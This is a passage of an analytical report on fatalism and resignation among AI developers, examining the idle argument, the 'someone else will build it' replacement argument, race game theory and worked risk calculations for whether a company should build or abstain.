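# Fatalism and resignation among AI developers and their effect on safety decisions

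## What fatalism among AI developers means, and what counts as a safety decision

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence are fatalistic about it, meaning they believe their own choices cannot change how the technology turns out. They usually express this in passing, by saying that AI is coming anyway, that someone is going to build it, or that one company more or less makes no difference. Resignation, by contrast, means no longer trying to change an outcome one dislikes, although people use "fatalism" for both in everyday speech.

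Fatalism among AI developers matters because they decide how long to test a powerful AI system, when to release it and how much to spend on making it safe. Developers who think that their choices change nothing may choose with less care. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens among staff at the leading companies. Much of what researchers know comes from other groups, such as academic AI researchers, executives speaking in public, and volunteers in experiments unrelated to AI.

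### Who builds frontier AI, and where safety decisions arise

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and to the few companies that build them. Late in 2026, the three leading companies were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google DeepMind's newest model, its fourth release in seven weeks, third behind one model from each of the other two. The gaps at the top were small. Earlier the same month, Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, gave Google's best model 60 points on the same index and Anthropic's 59, against 46 for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. When a single point separates two rivals, staff know that their company may well lose its place if it adds a month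 of testing.

A safety decision is a choice that trades speed, money or capability against lower risk. Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer uses to lower risk. The two overlap, but a company can make a safety decision without changing its safety investment, for example by releasing a model despite a worrying test result.

Managers make a safety decision when they divide staff and computing power between work that makes models more capable and work that makes them safer. Once a model exists, someone decides how much time to allow for testing it, for example to see whether it can help an amateur make a weapon or break into a computer network, and which results would hold back the release or call for extra safeguards. Companies also decide how closely to guard a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft, and tighter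 security slows down their own researchers, who need the weights every day. The largest decision is whether to pause, either by stopping a training run or by keeping a finished model off the market.

A chief executive or a board decides whether to pause a whole programme. A mid-level engineer makes smaller safety decisions, such as whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result, how plainly to write up a failure, or whether to ask for another two weeks at the release meeting. Many of these smaller decisions leave no record because they consist of not raising an objection. Fatalism could probably affect these unrecorded decisions most easily, and outsiders would have the most trouble seeing its effect on them.

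### Five things "it's inevitable anyway" can mean

A developer who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean any of the following, or several at once.

| | What the speaker means | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone will build advanced AI at some time | Belief | A lasting technical barrier, or a lasting worldwide ban |
| 2 | Someone will build it soon, whatever my company does | Belief | Rivals who slow down when one company does |
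| 3 | My own part makes no difference | Belief | A decision that one person's work or objection changed |
| 4 | It will turn out badly whatever anyone does | Belief | A safeguard or a policy that lowers the risk |
| 5 | I have stopped trying | Attitude | Nothing; it can be unwise, but it cannot be false |

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of people who expect AI to transform society, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the belief that advanced AI will eventually arrive. The strong version treats the transformation as certain. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that one could be surer of the event than of the technical steps leading to it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later called it humanity's destiny. The weak version treats it as likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it depends on present trends continuing and on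 superintelligence being technically feasible, and he considered both conditions probable but not guaranteed.

AI company leaders sometimes write as if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, were inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close reading of essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, finds that both present the arrival of AGI as the natural end of human progress. One small clue is that Altman wrote that the technique behind modern AI "worked", where another writer might have said that people made it work or bet on it. Evidence from rhetoric cannot establish what Altman believes. Both essays look forward to great benefits, which shows that a writer can present AGI as inevitable without suggesting that it must end badly.

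In June 2025, Elon Musk explained his decision to enter the AI race after years of hesitation by saying "it's happening whether I do it or not." *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark. Taken literally, it means that others will build the technology soon, with or without Musk. It may also mean that his own part makes no difference, but the wording is ambiguous. Musk added that the result would most likely be good, then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the chance that it would not be, and that he would at least like to be alive to see it. That is close to resignation, even though he expects a good outcome and is building as fast as possible, because people can resign themselves to one particular outcome and still work hard.

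So these meanings are distinct in logic as well as in practice. Someone can be certain that AI will arrive, and when, without thinking its outcome is settled, just as a city government certain of an earthquake can still choose its building code. Someone can also believe that their own part makes no difference without thinking the outcome is settled, because everyone's parts together may make a great deal of difference, as votes do. None of these beliefs amounts to giving up. The belief that "my part makes no difference" leads to giving up only with a further premise, roughly that effort is worthwhile only where it changes the result, and plenty of people reject that premise each time they vote. People can also give up without any of these beliefs, as when they are too tired to keep pushing for things they know they could get.

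In this report, an inevitability belief is the belief that someone will build advanced AI whatever any one person, company or country does. The term covers the belief about the race and the strong version of the belief about eventual arrival. Fatalism covers the belief that one's own part makes no difference and the belief that things will go badly whatever anyone does. It is always about a particular outcome, so a developer may be fatalistic about whether AGI arrives by 2030 but not about whether the next model ships with a known flaw.

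According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, ordinary speakers use the word for an attitude of resignation towards events they think inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from the way they in fact act. A developer can be resigned about a release without holding a view nearly that strong. Craig (1998), in an encyclopedia entry titled *Fatalism*, found the view that human choices have no influence on the future barely coherent and suggested that it might simply express "resigned acceptance". *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objected that this conflates fatalism with determinism and then refutes a claim that nobody had made. The objection matters for developers because the belief behind a fatalistic remark may sometimes be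 true, and an observer who treats every such remark as a mood will never check.

### Pessimism, determinism and forecasts about rivals

Pessimism about AI is a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is different from fatalism. Let *p*₁ be the probability of a catastrophe if a developer does a certain piece of safety work, and *p*₀ the probability if the developer does not. A pessimist thinks both probabilities are high, while a fatalist thinks *p*₀ = *p*₁, whatever their values. Someone who puts *p*₀ at 90 per cent and *p*₁ at 89 per cent is very pessimistic but not a fatalist, because they think the work reduces the risk by a full percentage point. Someone who puts both at 5 per cent is a fatalist even though they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

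Public estimates nearly always concern the level of risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 per cent for something going "quite catastrophically wrong", and a range from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, of perhaps 5 to perhaps 50 per cent for human extinction within about a year of human-level AI. We can't infer from either figure whether Amodei or Legg thinks more effort would reduce the risk. The same supplement sketches an engineer who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone and that one person's actions barely change the odds, and who therefore takes the salary. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a little truth in this picture of AI companies, but that cynics exaggerate it.

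Scholars also confuse pessimism with fatalism. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, as "explicitly fatalistic". Yet the same passage reports MIRI's warning that catastrophe will follow unless governments intervene quickly and drastically. Anyone who demands a treaty because it would prevent the disaster believes that *p*₀ is far above *p*₁, at least for governments. MIRI's view is among the most pessimistic on AI, but it is the opposite of fatalism as defined here.

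Technological determinism is a theory about technology in general. Its strong form, as Jedlička (2026) describes it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. The weak form accepts that society pushes back but still gives technical momentum the leading role. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, summarises two classic authors whose positions are subtler than the label suggests. Jacques Ellul thought that technology was coming to look like an unstoppable force, and blamed this on people who had given up responsibility for it. Langdon Winner thought that people may control individual inventions while innovation as a whole drifts, leaving everyone to adapt to consequences that nobody intended.

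In Winner's account, a company could control its next model and still have no say over where the field is going. That kind of determinism supports the belief that advanced AI will arrive, but it gives an engineer no reason to skip a test. Jedlička, who thinks determinism fits much of human history badly, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. People also made the door, so human choice affects both the creation of a technology and its use. Dotson (2015) treats determinism as a belief with social causes and asks how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. This approach is more useful for studying developers, because people can act on a theory even if it is false.

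A sober forecast that rivals will keep developing AI is a claim about a handful of companies and governments. It rests on ordinary evidence, such as the pace of releases, the money already committed and the lack of any agreement to stop, and requires no theory of technology. Someone who rejects determinism altogether can accept the forecast, then drop it if the rivals sign a treaty.

In public debate, the forecast and the theory are hard to tell apart. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often spoke of AI's development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study attributes his conclusion to a belief in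 inevitability, but a judgment that a pause lacked political support would explain it equally well. Blumenthal could also influence the outcome he was predicting, as one of the hundred senators whose votes would help decide whether Congress imposed a pause.

Believing a forecast about a race can also help make it true. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, Fisher and Severini say that people who are convinced transformative AI is coming feel pressure to get there first, and that this pressure speeds up the race. The forecast may still be correct, but a developer who cites the race as a plain fact about the world is also contributing to it in a small way.

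### The idle argument and Chrysippus's reply

The step from "it will happen" to "so there is no point in my doing anything" is more than two thousand years old. Cicero, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BCE, reports it in the form of a sick man wondering whether to call a doctor. It goes like this:

1. If fate has it that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has it that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
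3. Fate has it one way or the other.
4. So calling a doctor is pointless.

The Greeks called this the idle argument because anyone who followed it would do nothing all their life. Cicero noticed that the argument doesn't need fate, only the premise that "you will recover" has always been true or always been false. An AI developer could reason the same way: AI will either turn out well or it won't. If it will, it will do so whether or not I run this test. If it won't, my test can't change that. So I may as well skip the test.

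Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BCE, believed in fate, so he had to explain why it doesn't make action pointless. He distinguished simple from compound fates. "Socrates will die on this day" is simple, since the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will father Oedipus" is compound, because Laius can't father a child without sleeping with a woman. Similarly, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called such pairs "confatal", meaning that the outcome is fated only together with the act that brings it about. If a patient is fated to recover, it may be because of the doctor, in which case the visit is fated too.

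The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* judges this reply exactly right. The fault lies in the words "whether or not". *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) states the general form of the premise as the claim that if an event will occur, it will occur whatever you do. That does not follow. Uzquiano's textbook chapter *Fatalism* identifies a closely related mistake, which is to infer that something is necessary because it is true. It is necessary that if a sea battle will take place tomorrow, then one will take place, but it does not follow that the battle itself is necessary.

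Cicero recorded an objection to Chrysippus's reply from the sceptic Carneades, who argued that if earlier causes fix everything, they also fix the visit to the doctor, and then nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had shown that acts can matter, but not that anyone is free to choose them. Scholars still argue over other versions of the lazy argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one, by a later critic of the Stoics, as an effective objection to their position. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Chrysippus's reply seems to show that the version without fate goes wrong, but it remains unclear exactly where.

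Most of this debate does not concern AI developers, because a forecast about AI does not require that everything be fated. The relevant part is Chrysippus's concession that some fates are simple, meaning that the outcome happens whatever the person does. Whether an outcome depends on a particular act is a question of fact that cannot be settled by logic alone. "Someone will build AGI within ten years" is confatal with the labour of thousands of engineers, meaning that it depends on their work and would be false if they all stayed at home. But it may well be true whether or not one particular engineer comes in to work. Chrysippus's reply therefore answers a developer who concludes from a forecast alone that all effort is futile. It is much weaker against a developer who says "my own part makes no difference", especially one who adds that someone else would take the job. That replacement argument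 needs a separate answer.

### Three developers with one forecast

Suppose Adler, Brandt and Costa work for the same company. All three expect several firms to build AGI within five years, whether or not their employer is among them, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. They share the beliefs about eventual arrival and about the race. None of them thinks AI is bound to turn out badly, since each sees an 80 per cent chance that it will go well. Any of them could still be fatalistic about the risk, by believing that nobody can change the 20 per cent.

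The forecast does not stop Adler from joining a safety team. The natural explanation is that Adler accepts having no influence over when AGI arrives but expects to have some over how safe it will be. In Chrysippus's terms, Adler takes a good outcome to be "confatal" with safety work, including Adler's own, meaning that the outcome is fated to come about through that work. Better pay or more interesting problems could also explain the choice.

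Brandt used to argue for longer tests at every release meeting, and has stopped. This case is the hardest of the three to interpret. Brandt may have learned that the meeting never moves a deadline, which would be a belief about having no influence, and quite possibly a correct one. Brandt may think that the risk is fixed and that longer tests would find nothing anyone could repair. Or Brandt may be worn out, still wanting longer tests but no longer asking for them, which is resignation in the strict sense. Brandt may also have stopped for reasons unrelated to fatalism, either because the tests have become good enough or to save influence for a more important dispute. A colleague would see the same behavior in every case, and the effect on testing time may be the same too, but the remedies would differ. If Brandt had lost faith in the meeting, a manager who gave it real power to delay a release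 would get Brandt arguing again, but the same change might do little if Brandt was exhausted.

Resignation can mean leaving a job or accepting an outcome as inevitable, and a person can do the first without the second. Suppose Costa, an engineer at an AI company, quits. Costa may believe that one engineer's work matters a great deal and was speeding up something dangerous, which is the opposite of fatalism. Or Costa may believe that leaving changes nothing and simply want no part in the result. Costa may also plan to keep pressing for slower development from outside, and in that case has not given up. The effect on the company's safety investment depends on whether Costa worked on safety and who fills the post.

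All three would give the same answer if asked whether AGI is inevitable. More specific questions would distinguish them, such as "Would the tests have run longer if you had argued for it?" and "Do you still wish that they had?"

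## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Suppose that Costa's employer fills the vacant post within a month, with an engineer who is just as good. Quitting has then changed very little, and a colleague who shares Costa's worries may conclude that there is nothing wrong with staying. This is the replacement argument. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. If we do not build advanced AI, others will.
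2. The result will then be no better than if we had built it.
3. An act that makes the result no worse is not wrong.
4. So we may build it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. "We" can mean an engineer, a company or a country, and a premise that holds for one may fail for another.

Companies can strengthen the argument by changing the second premise to say that the result will be worse without them, because other developers are less careful. If that is true, a careful developer has a positive reason to build.

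This argument is older than AI. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, call it "replacement logic" and collect examples from politics and business. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain should not suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with fewer scruples. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief imprisoned for helping to hide huge losses at the American company Enron, said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues suspect that claims like Johnson's are often just excuses.

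In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained a decision to join Anthropic and help design the character of its Claude models. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify this risk. In Carlsmith's view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it instead. Carlsmith adds that some versions of this justification are bad, such as when a person expects others to go ahead and simply doesn't want to miss the excitement.

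### Whether others would build it, and how soon

The history of other technologies is relevant to whether anyone could stop AI altogether. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* points out that people who find the obstacles to a slowdown overwhelming often work enthusiastically on making AI safe, which is not obviously easier. For a single company, though, the first premise is plausible enough to accept for now.

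Even if others will build it, they may build it later if a company stays out, because that company's researchers and money stay out too, at least for a while. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, conceded this in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. He expected progress to slow slightly if everyone who thinks AI very dangerous kept away from AI companies entirely, and he would welcome that, other things being equal. But he thinks the withdrawal would do more harm than good, because the people left in the field would be the ones who worry least. Both sides therefore agree that delay has some value, but disagree about how much delay a withdrawal would cause and how much harm it would do.

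The value of a delay depends on how people use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race leaves less time for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and draws money and researchers away from safety. If that is right, a year's delay is worth more than an extra year of the same hurried work.

An engineer might accept all this and reply that one person's share of any delay is too small to matter. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", answers with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's dinner, a bowl of a hundred beans. Before the next raid they develop scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean,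 so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, yet the villagers are as hungry as before.

Jonathan Glover, a British moral philosopher, concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person who contributes to it is responsible for a fraction, even if only the combined harm is noticeable. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If a thousand engineers together bring AGI forward by a year, each is, by this principle, responsible for just under nine hours. An election is different because winning doesn't come in degrees, and a vote changes who wins only if it makes or breaks a tie.

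The principle does not answer the objection that Costa would be replaced, because a thousand engineers minus Costa plus one is still a thousand. For this reason, Glover treats "someone else will do it" as a separate argument that is harder to answer. But if the successor comes from a rival company, that company now has a vacancy to fill, and the chain continues until somebody joins from outside the field or a post stays empty. Quitting therefore leaves the field as capable as before only if equally able people are waiting to get in.

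### Whether the substitute would be worse

Philosophy's best-known case of a job that will go to someone worse if a person refuses it comes from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has poor health and small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the post would go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would push the research along with "greater zeal". He wants George to take the job partly because that zeal alarms him.

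George knows all this because Williams wrote it into the story. A real applicant seldom knows who would get the job instead, let alone how hard that person would work. Williams admitted that examples of this kind arbitrarily cut off other courses of action.

Glover's paper describes some of these side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful to do, which the other candidate might never have done. Colleagues may think better of weapons research if someone they respect joins it, and a refusal on principle may have a small effect the other way. Refusing also leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover considers taking the job and quietly working as slowly as possible, but warns that a person who lives a lie at work may have trouble keeping dishonesty out of the rest of life. He thinks these side effects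 normally give good reasons to refuse, but that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might rightly accept. George fits that description rather well.

George's case is a poor model for an AI company in one important respect. George keeps the zealot out by taking the only post, whereas a company that enters the race leaves its careless rival in place and gives it another competitor to worry about. "Better us than them" is therefore a stronger argument for an engineer who takes a job than for the founders of a company, unless the company can displace its rivals or change how they behave.

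Karnofsky described three ways a frontier company might improve AI safety. It can develop safety measures cheap enough that others copy them. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which puts pressure on competitors to improve. It can also use its access to the most powerful models to gather and publish evidence of danger. As Wiblin notes, Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so Karnofsky has a large financial stake in the company's success. That is a reason to test each of his claims, which can be done, for instance, by seeing whether competitors copied the safety measures.

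Entering the race may also make matters worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing substantially raises the risk of catastrophe and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They write mainly about powerful countries, but their doubts about what the winner gains apply to companies too. If winning does not bring complete control over the losers, a careful winner can't stop a careless loser from building the same thing six months later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that developers who are willing to abandon safety may win. A careful company must then either fall behind and lose the influence it entered the race to gain, or speed up and become less careful.

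Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, and feels worse about the AI industry when imagining it without Anthropic. But Carlsmith is less sure of this than is comfortable, and notes that the thought experiment requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be at other companies, in government or in independent safety research.

### Building and abstaining in numbers

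Suppose a company's managers think there is a 95 per cent chance that others will build advanced AI if the company doesn't, and that the others' system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. They think their own system would have an 8 per cent chance. If the company abstains, the chance of disaster is 0.95 × 10 per cent, or 9.5 per cent. If it builds, the chance is 8 per cent, so building looks better by 1.5 percentage points.

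The sum changes quickly once the company's entry affects anyone else.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| We abstain | 0.95 × 10% | 9.5% |
| We build, and our system replaces theirs | 8% | 8% |
| The same, but our entry hurries the field and raises our own risk | 10% | 10% |
| We build, but have only one chance in three of being first | ⅓ × 8% + ⅔ × 10% | 9.3% |
| The same, but our entry raises the rivals' risk to 11% | ⅓ × 8% + ⅔ × 11% | 10% |
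| We build, and the others may build as well | 1 − (0.92 × 0.905) | 16.7% |

The case for building is strongest in the second row, which assumes that the company is certain to be first and that whoever is first determines the outcome. If the company has a one-in-three chance of being first, nearly all of the advantage of building disappears. The rest would disappear too if the company's entry raised the rivals' risk from 10 to 10.25 per cent.

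In the last row, either system can cause a disaster by itself, and the two fail independently. Independence is an extreme assumption, since companies use similar methods and might well make the same mistakes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) raises a milder version, in which a second developer adds some risk because the two do not always fail together. Even then, the added risk can outweigh a gain of one and a half points.

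The simple comparison in the first two rows follows a general rule. Let *q* be the probability that others build if we abstain, *r* the risk if they do, and *s* the risk if we do. Building is safer only when *s* < *q* × *r*, or equivalently when *s*/*r* < *q*. Here *s*/*r* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.95. Because only the ratio of the two risks matters, a company can apply the rule without settling whether AI is 1 per cent or 50 per cent likely to end in disaster. But it has to know that its own system, built at the pace of the race it is joining, would carry a risk more than 5 per cent lower, in relative terms, than its rivals' systems.

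To go beyond the simple case, the company's managers would also need to know how likely they are to be first, whether being first would stop anyone else, how much their entry would change the speed and care of everyone else's work, and how much safer a delay would make the others. If staying out gave the rivals enough extra time to reduce their risk from 10 to 8 per cent, the overall risk would be 7.6 per cent, and the company should stay out.

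Nobody can measure these quantities directly, because they concern systems that do not exist yet and choices that rivals have not made. Managers must guess, and they have an incentive to guess in their own favour. If the leaders of three companies each enter the field because they believe their own company is the safest, at least two of them are wrong.

The calculation counts only disaster. Someone who cares about the benefits of AI will also count the 5 per cent chance that nobody builds it as a loss, and someone who fears what a rival government would do with the technology may accept a somewhat higher risk to keep it out of that government's hands. Either consideration could reasonably decide a close result in favour of building. But these are additional arguments, and people who rely on them should say so.

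### When every company reasons this way

The figure of 95 per cent is partly a guess about what other companies will decide, and they may be making the same guess about us. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes this sort of reasoning as having a "perversely self-fulfilling character". Its example is a company that builds computer emulations of human brains and mistreats them because competitors would otherwise gain an edge. If every such company acts on that reasoning, together they create the competition each one fears. That competition would ease if they all ignored the reasoning.

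*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to model the race to AGI, assuming that a catastrophe hurts every player, whoever causes it. In the example above, suppose that each company is certain the other will build, and that both systems carry a 10 per cent risk. Each company then faces the same 10 per cent risk whether or not it builds, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision, however terrible it would be. Only the prize for winning matters, and both companies race as if there were no danger. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. A smaller prize would give the players less reason to race.

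Carlsmith's essay has an example with a more hopeful structure. Two countries, ours and another, can each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if ours gets there first, 60 per cent if theirs does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If they are going to rush, we probably should too, because 50 is less than 60 and we would prefer to be in charge afterwards. If they are going to wait, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and it could easily be better for us to wait as well.

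In this example, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. That makes it a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Many people instead describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a developer who announces that rivals will certainly race may cause them to do so.

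Karnofsky denies that the real situation has either structure. He told Wiblin that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic pulled out. In his analogy, a person who fights off tigers in the wilderness has not betrayed a partner in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith largely agrees about the most determined racers. He rejects the idea that Anthropic should stop simply because it would like everyone to stop, since those racers would not follow its example.

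Some later evidence counts against Karnofsky's picture of the rivals. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". This is only a hope, but one would not expect it from a rival determined to race. Still, a single determined racer is enough to make the first premise true. If there were five rivals and each had an even chance of stopping, independently of the others, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all five stopped. However, the one that carried on might be years behind the leaders, in which case their stopping would still have delayed the technology by those years.

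Glover argues that asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help answer this argument. The philosopher David Lyons had pointed out that a fair version of the question must describe the act in full. It must ask what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job *that an equally qualified person would otherwise take*, and the answer is the same as for one scientist. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description leads to bad advice. For example, a country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because the others had kept their weapons.

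Glover gives more weight to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it, as in a run on a currency. A company that enters or leaves the AI race might set off such a spiral, though nobody can say in advance how many companies would have to do so to start one. Williams thought that George's example would influence nobody, partly because George was not in a public position, but the head of a frontier AI company is in a very public one.

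A related worry is that people who are allowed to excuse themselves by careful reasoning about consequences will often reason carelessly and in their own interest. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover's paper, bluntly describes his solution as keeping the reasoning secret from most people. AI company leaders can't do that, because they make the argument in public, where their competitors hear it.

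A developer who regrets the race can at least try to end it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI researchers who say "if we don't do it, China will do it first" seldom go on to mention a treaty. Someone who truly thought both outcomes terrible would look for a third. This point bears on whether the argument is sound, because whether someone else builds the technology depends on what developers and governments decide. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall that people gave other reasons when OpenAI began, and they suspect that this one came later. Even if it did, the argument could still be sound, since people can find a good reason late.

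### Taking part in what would happen anyway

The third premise, that an act is not wrong if it makes the result no worse, comes naturally to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone. Without some limit, it excuses a great deal. Glover observes that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so on this premise it would make no difference who took the job. Most people won't accept that. Yet Glover thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find the argument very hard to refute, which is why he puts so much weight on side effects.

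Williams attacked the premise. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this far from obvious, because the calculation leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the other chemist speeds up the weapons research, that results from the other chemist's actions and aims. Williams argued that holding George equally responsible for it lets other people's projects decide what George does with his life. George has built part of that life around his opposition to these weapons, but utilitarianism treats this commitment as one more satisfaction to add to the total, and overrides it when doing so would make the total greater.

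Glover was not persuaded. He took a principle from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn: lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. People who follow this principle avoid doing wrong themselves, but others may suffer as a result. Glover recalled the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners try to hold on, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover wrote that we can admire the character of people who refuse to take part and still think they sometimes choose wrongly.

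Their disagreement matters less for the simple replacement argument than for the stronger one, "better us than them." Glover objects that refusing makes things worse for others. But if the result will be the same either way, an engineer with a moral objection to the work can refuse without harming anyone else. The simple argument therefore permits refusing as much as building. Only the stronger argument implies that refusing leaves others worse off, and it depends on the uncertain numbers above.

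Carlsmith applies the dispute to AI companies without fully settling it. A person who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. A particular job, such as safety research, may still do more good than harm. Moral duties might forbid even that job, but Carlsmith's intuition is that for some safety researchers they do not. Carlsmith's later essay includes a version of Williams's reason among the possible reasons for a whole company to leave the race: a developer might find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway.

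### What the argument permits

Even if every premise is true, the argument can justify at most taking part. It compares a world in which we build with one in which others build instead, and its reasoning about substitutes doesn't apply to the choice between building carefully and building carelessly. If Costa leaves, someone else may do Costa's job, but if Costa's company skips a test on its own model before release, no rival will run that test for it.

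The stronger version of the argument works only if the developer is careful. The managers in the example can justify building because their system carries an 8 per cent risk, while abstaining leaves a risk of 9.5 per cent. If they cut enough corners to raise their own risk to 9.5 per cent, they no longer have a reason to be in the race. Carlsmith similarly concludes that Anthropic should be extremely vigilant about the risk its own work adds, and that it may one day have to drop out of the race alone.

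A manager could object that a company which tests for too long will fall behind, and then its care helps nobody. This is a serious objection, but whether it holds depends on the figures. Suppose the company with a one in three chance of being first, where the overall risk was 9.3 per cent, drops some tests. This raises its chance of being first to one half and its own risk from 8 to 9 per cent. The overall risk is now ½ × 9 + ½ × 10, or 9.5 per cent, so the company is more likely to win but everyone is slightly less safe. If its own risk had risen only to 8.5 per cent, the overall risk would have been 9.25 per cent, slightly lower than before. The manager therefore has to show what the time saved will gain and what the missing tests would have caught. Others will build AI whether or not the company drops the tests, so that fact alone doesn't show which choice is safer.

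George faces the same limit if he accepts the post. His reason for working in the laboratory is that he will push the research less hard than the other man would, and that reason no longer holds if he becomes just as zealous.

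## Whether the development of advanced AI can be stopped or slowed

The first premise of the replacement argument, that others will build advanced AI if we don't, is an empirical claim. People who say that AI can't be stopped may mean that nobody can prevent it for good, that nobody can delay it, or that nobody can make its builders take more care. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Once engineers had a working petrol engine, cars were probably bound to follow, but governments still decided when to require seat belts.

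The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that people have far more control over when AGI arrives than AI's promoters admit. Lovely thinks it matters a great deal whether it comes in "five, 20 or 100 years", but concedes that if humanity survives for many millennia, nobody can know that it won't eventually build AGI.

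### How quickly rivals catch up

If one leading company paused, others would soon pass the point where it stopped. Their lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day each of these models came out with the day a company first offered a closed model that scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

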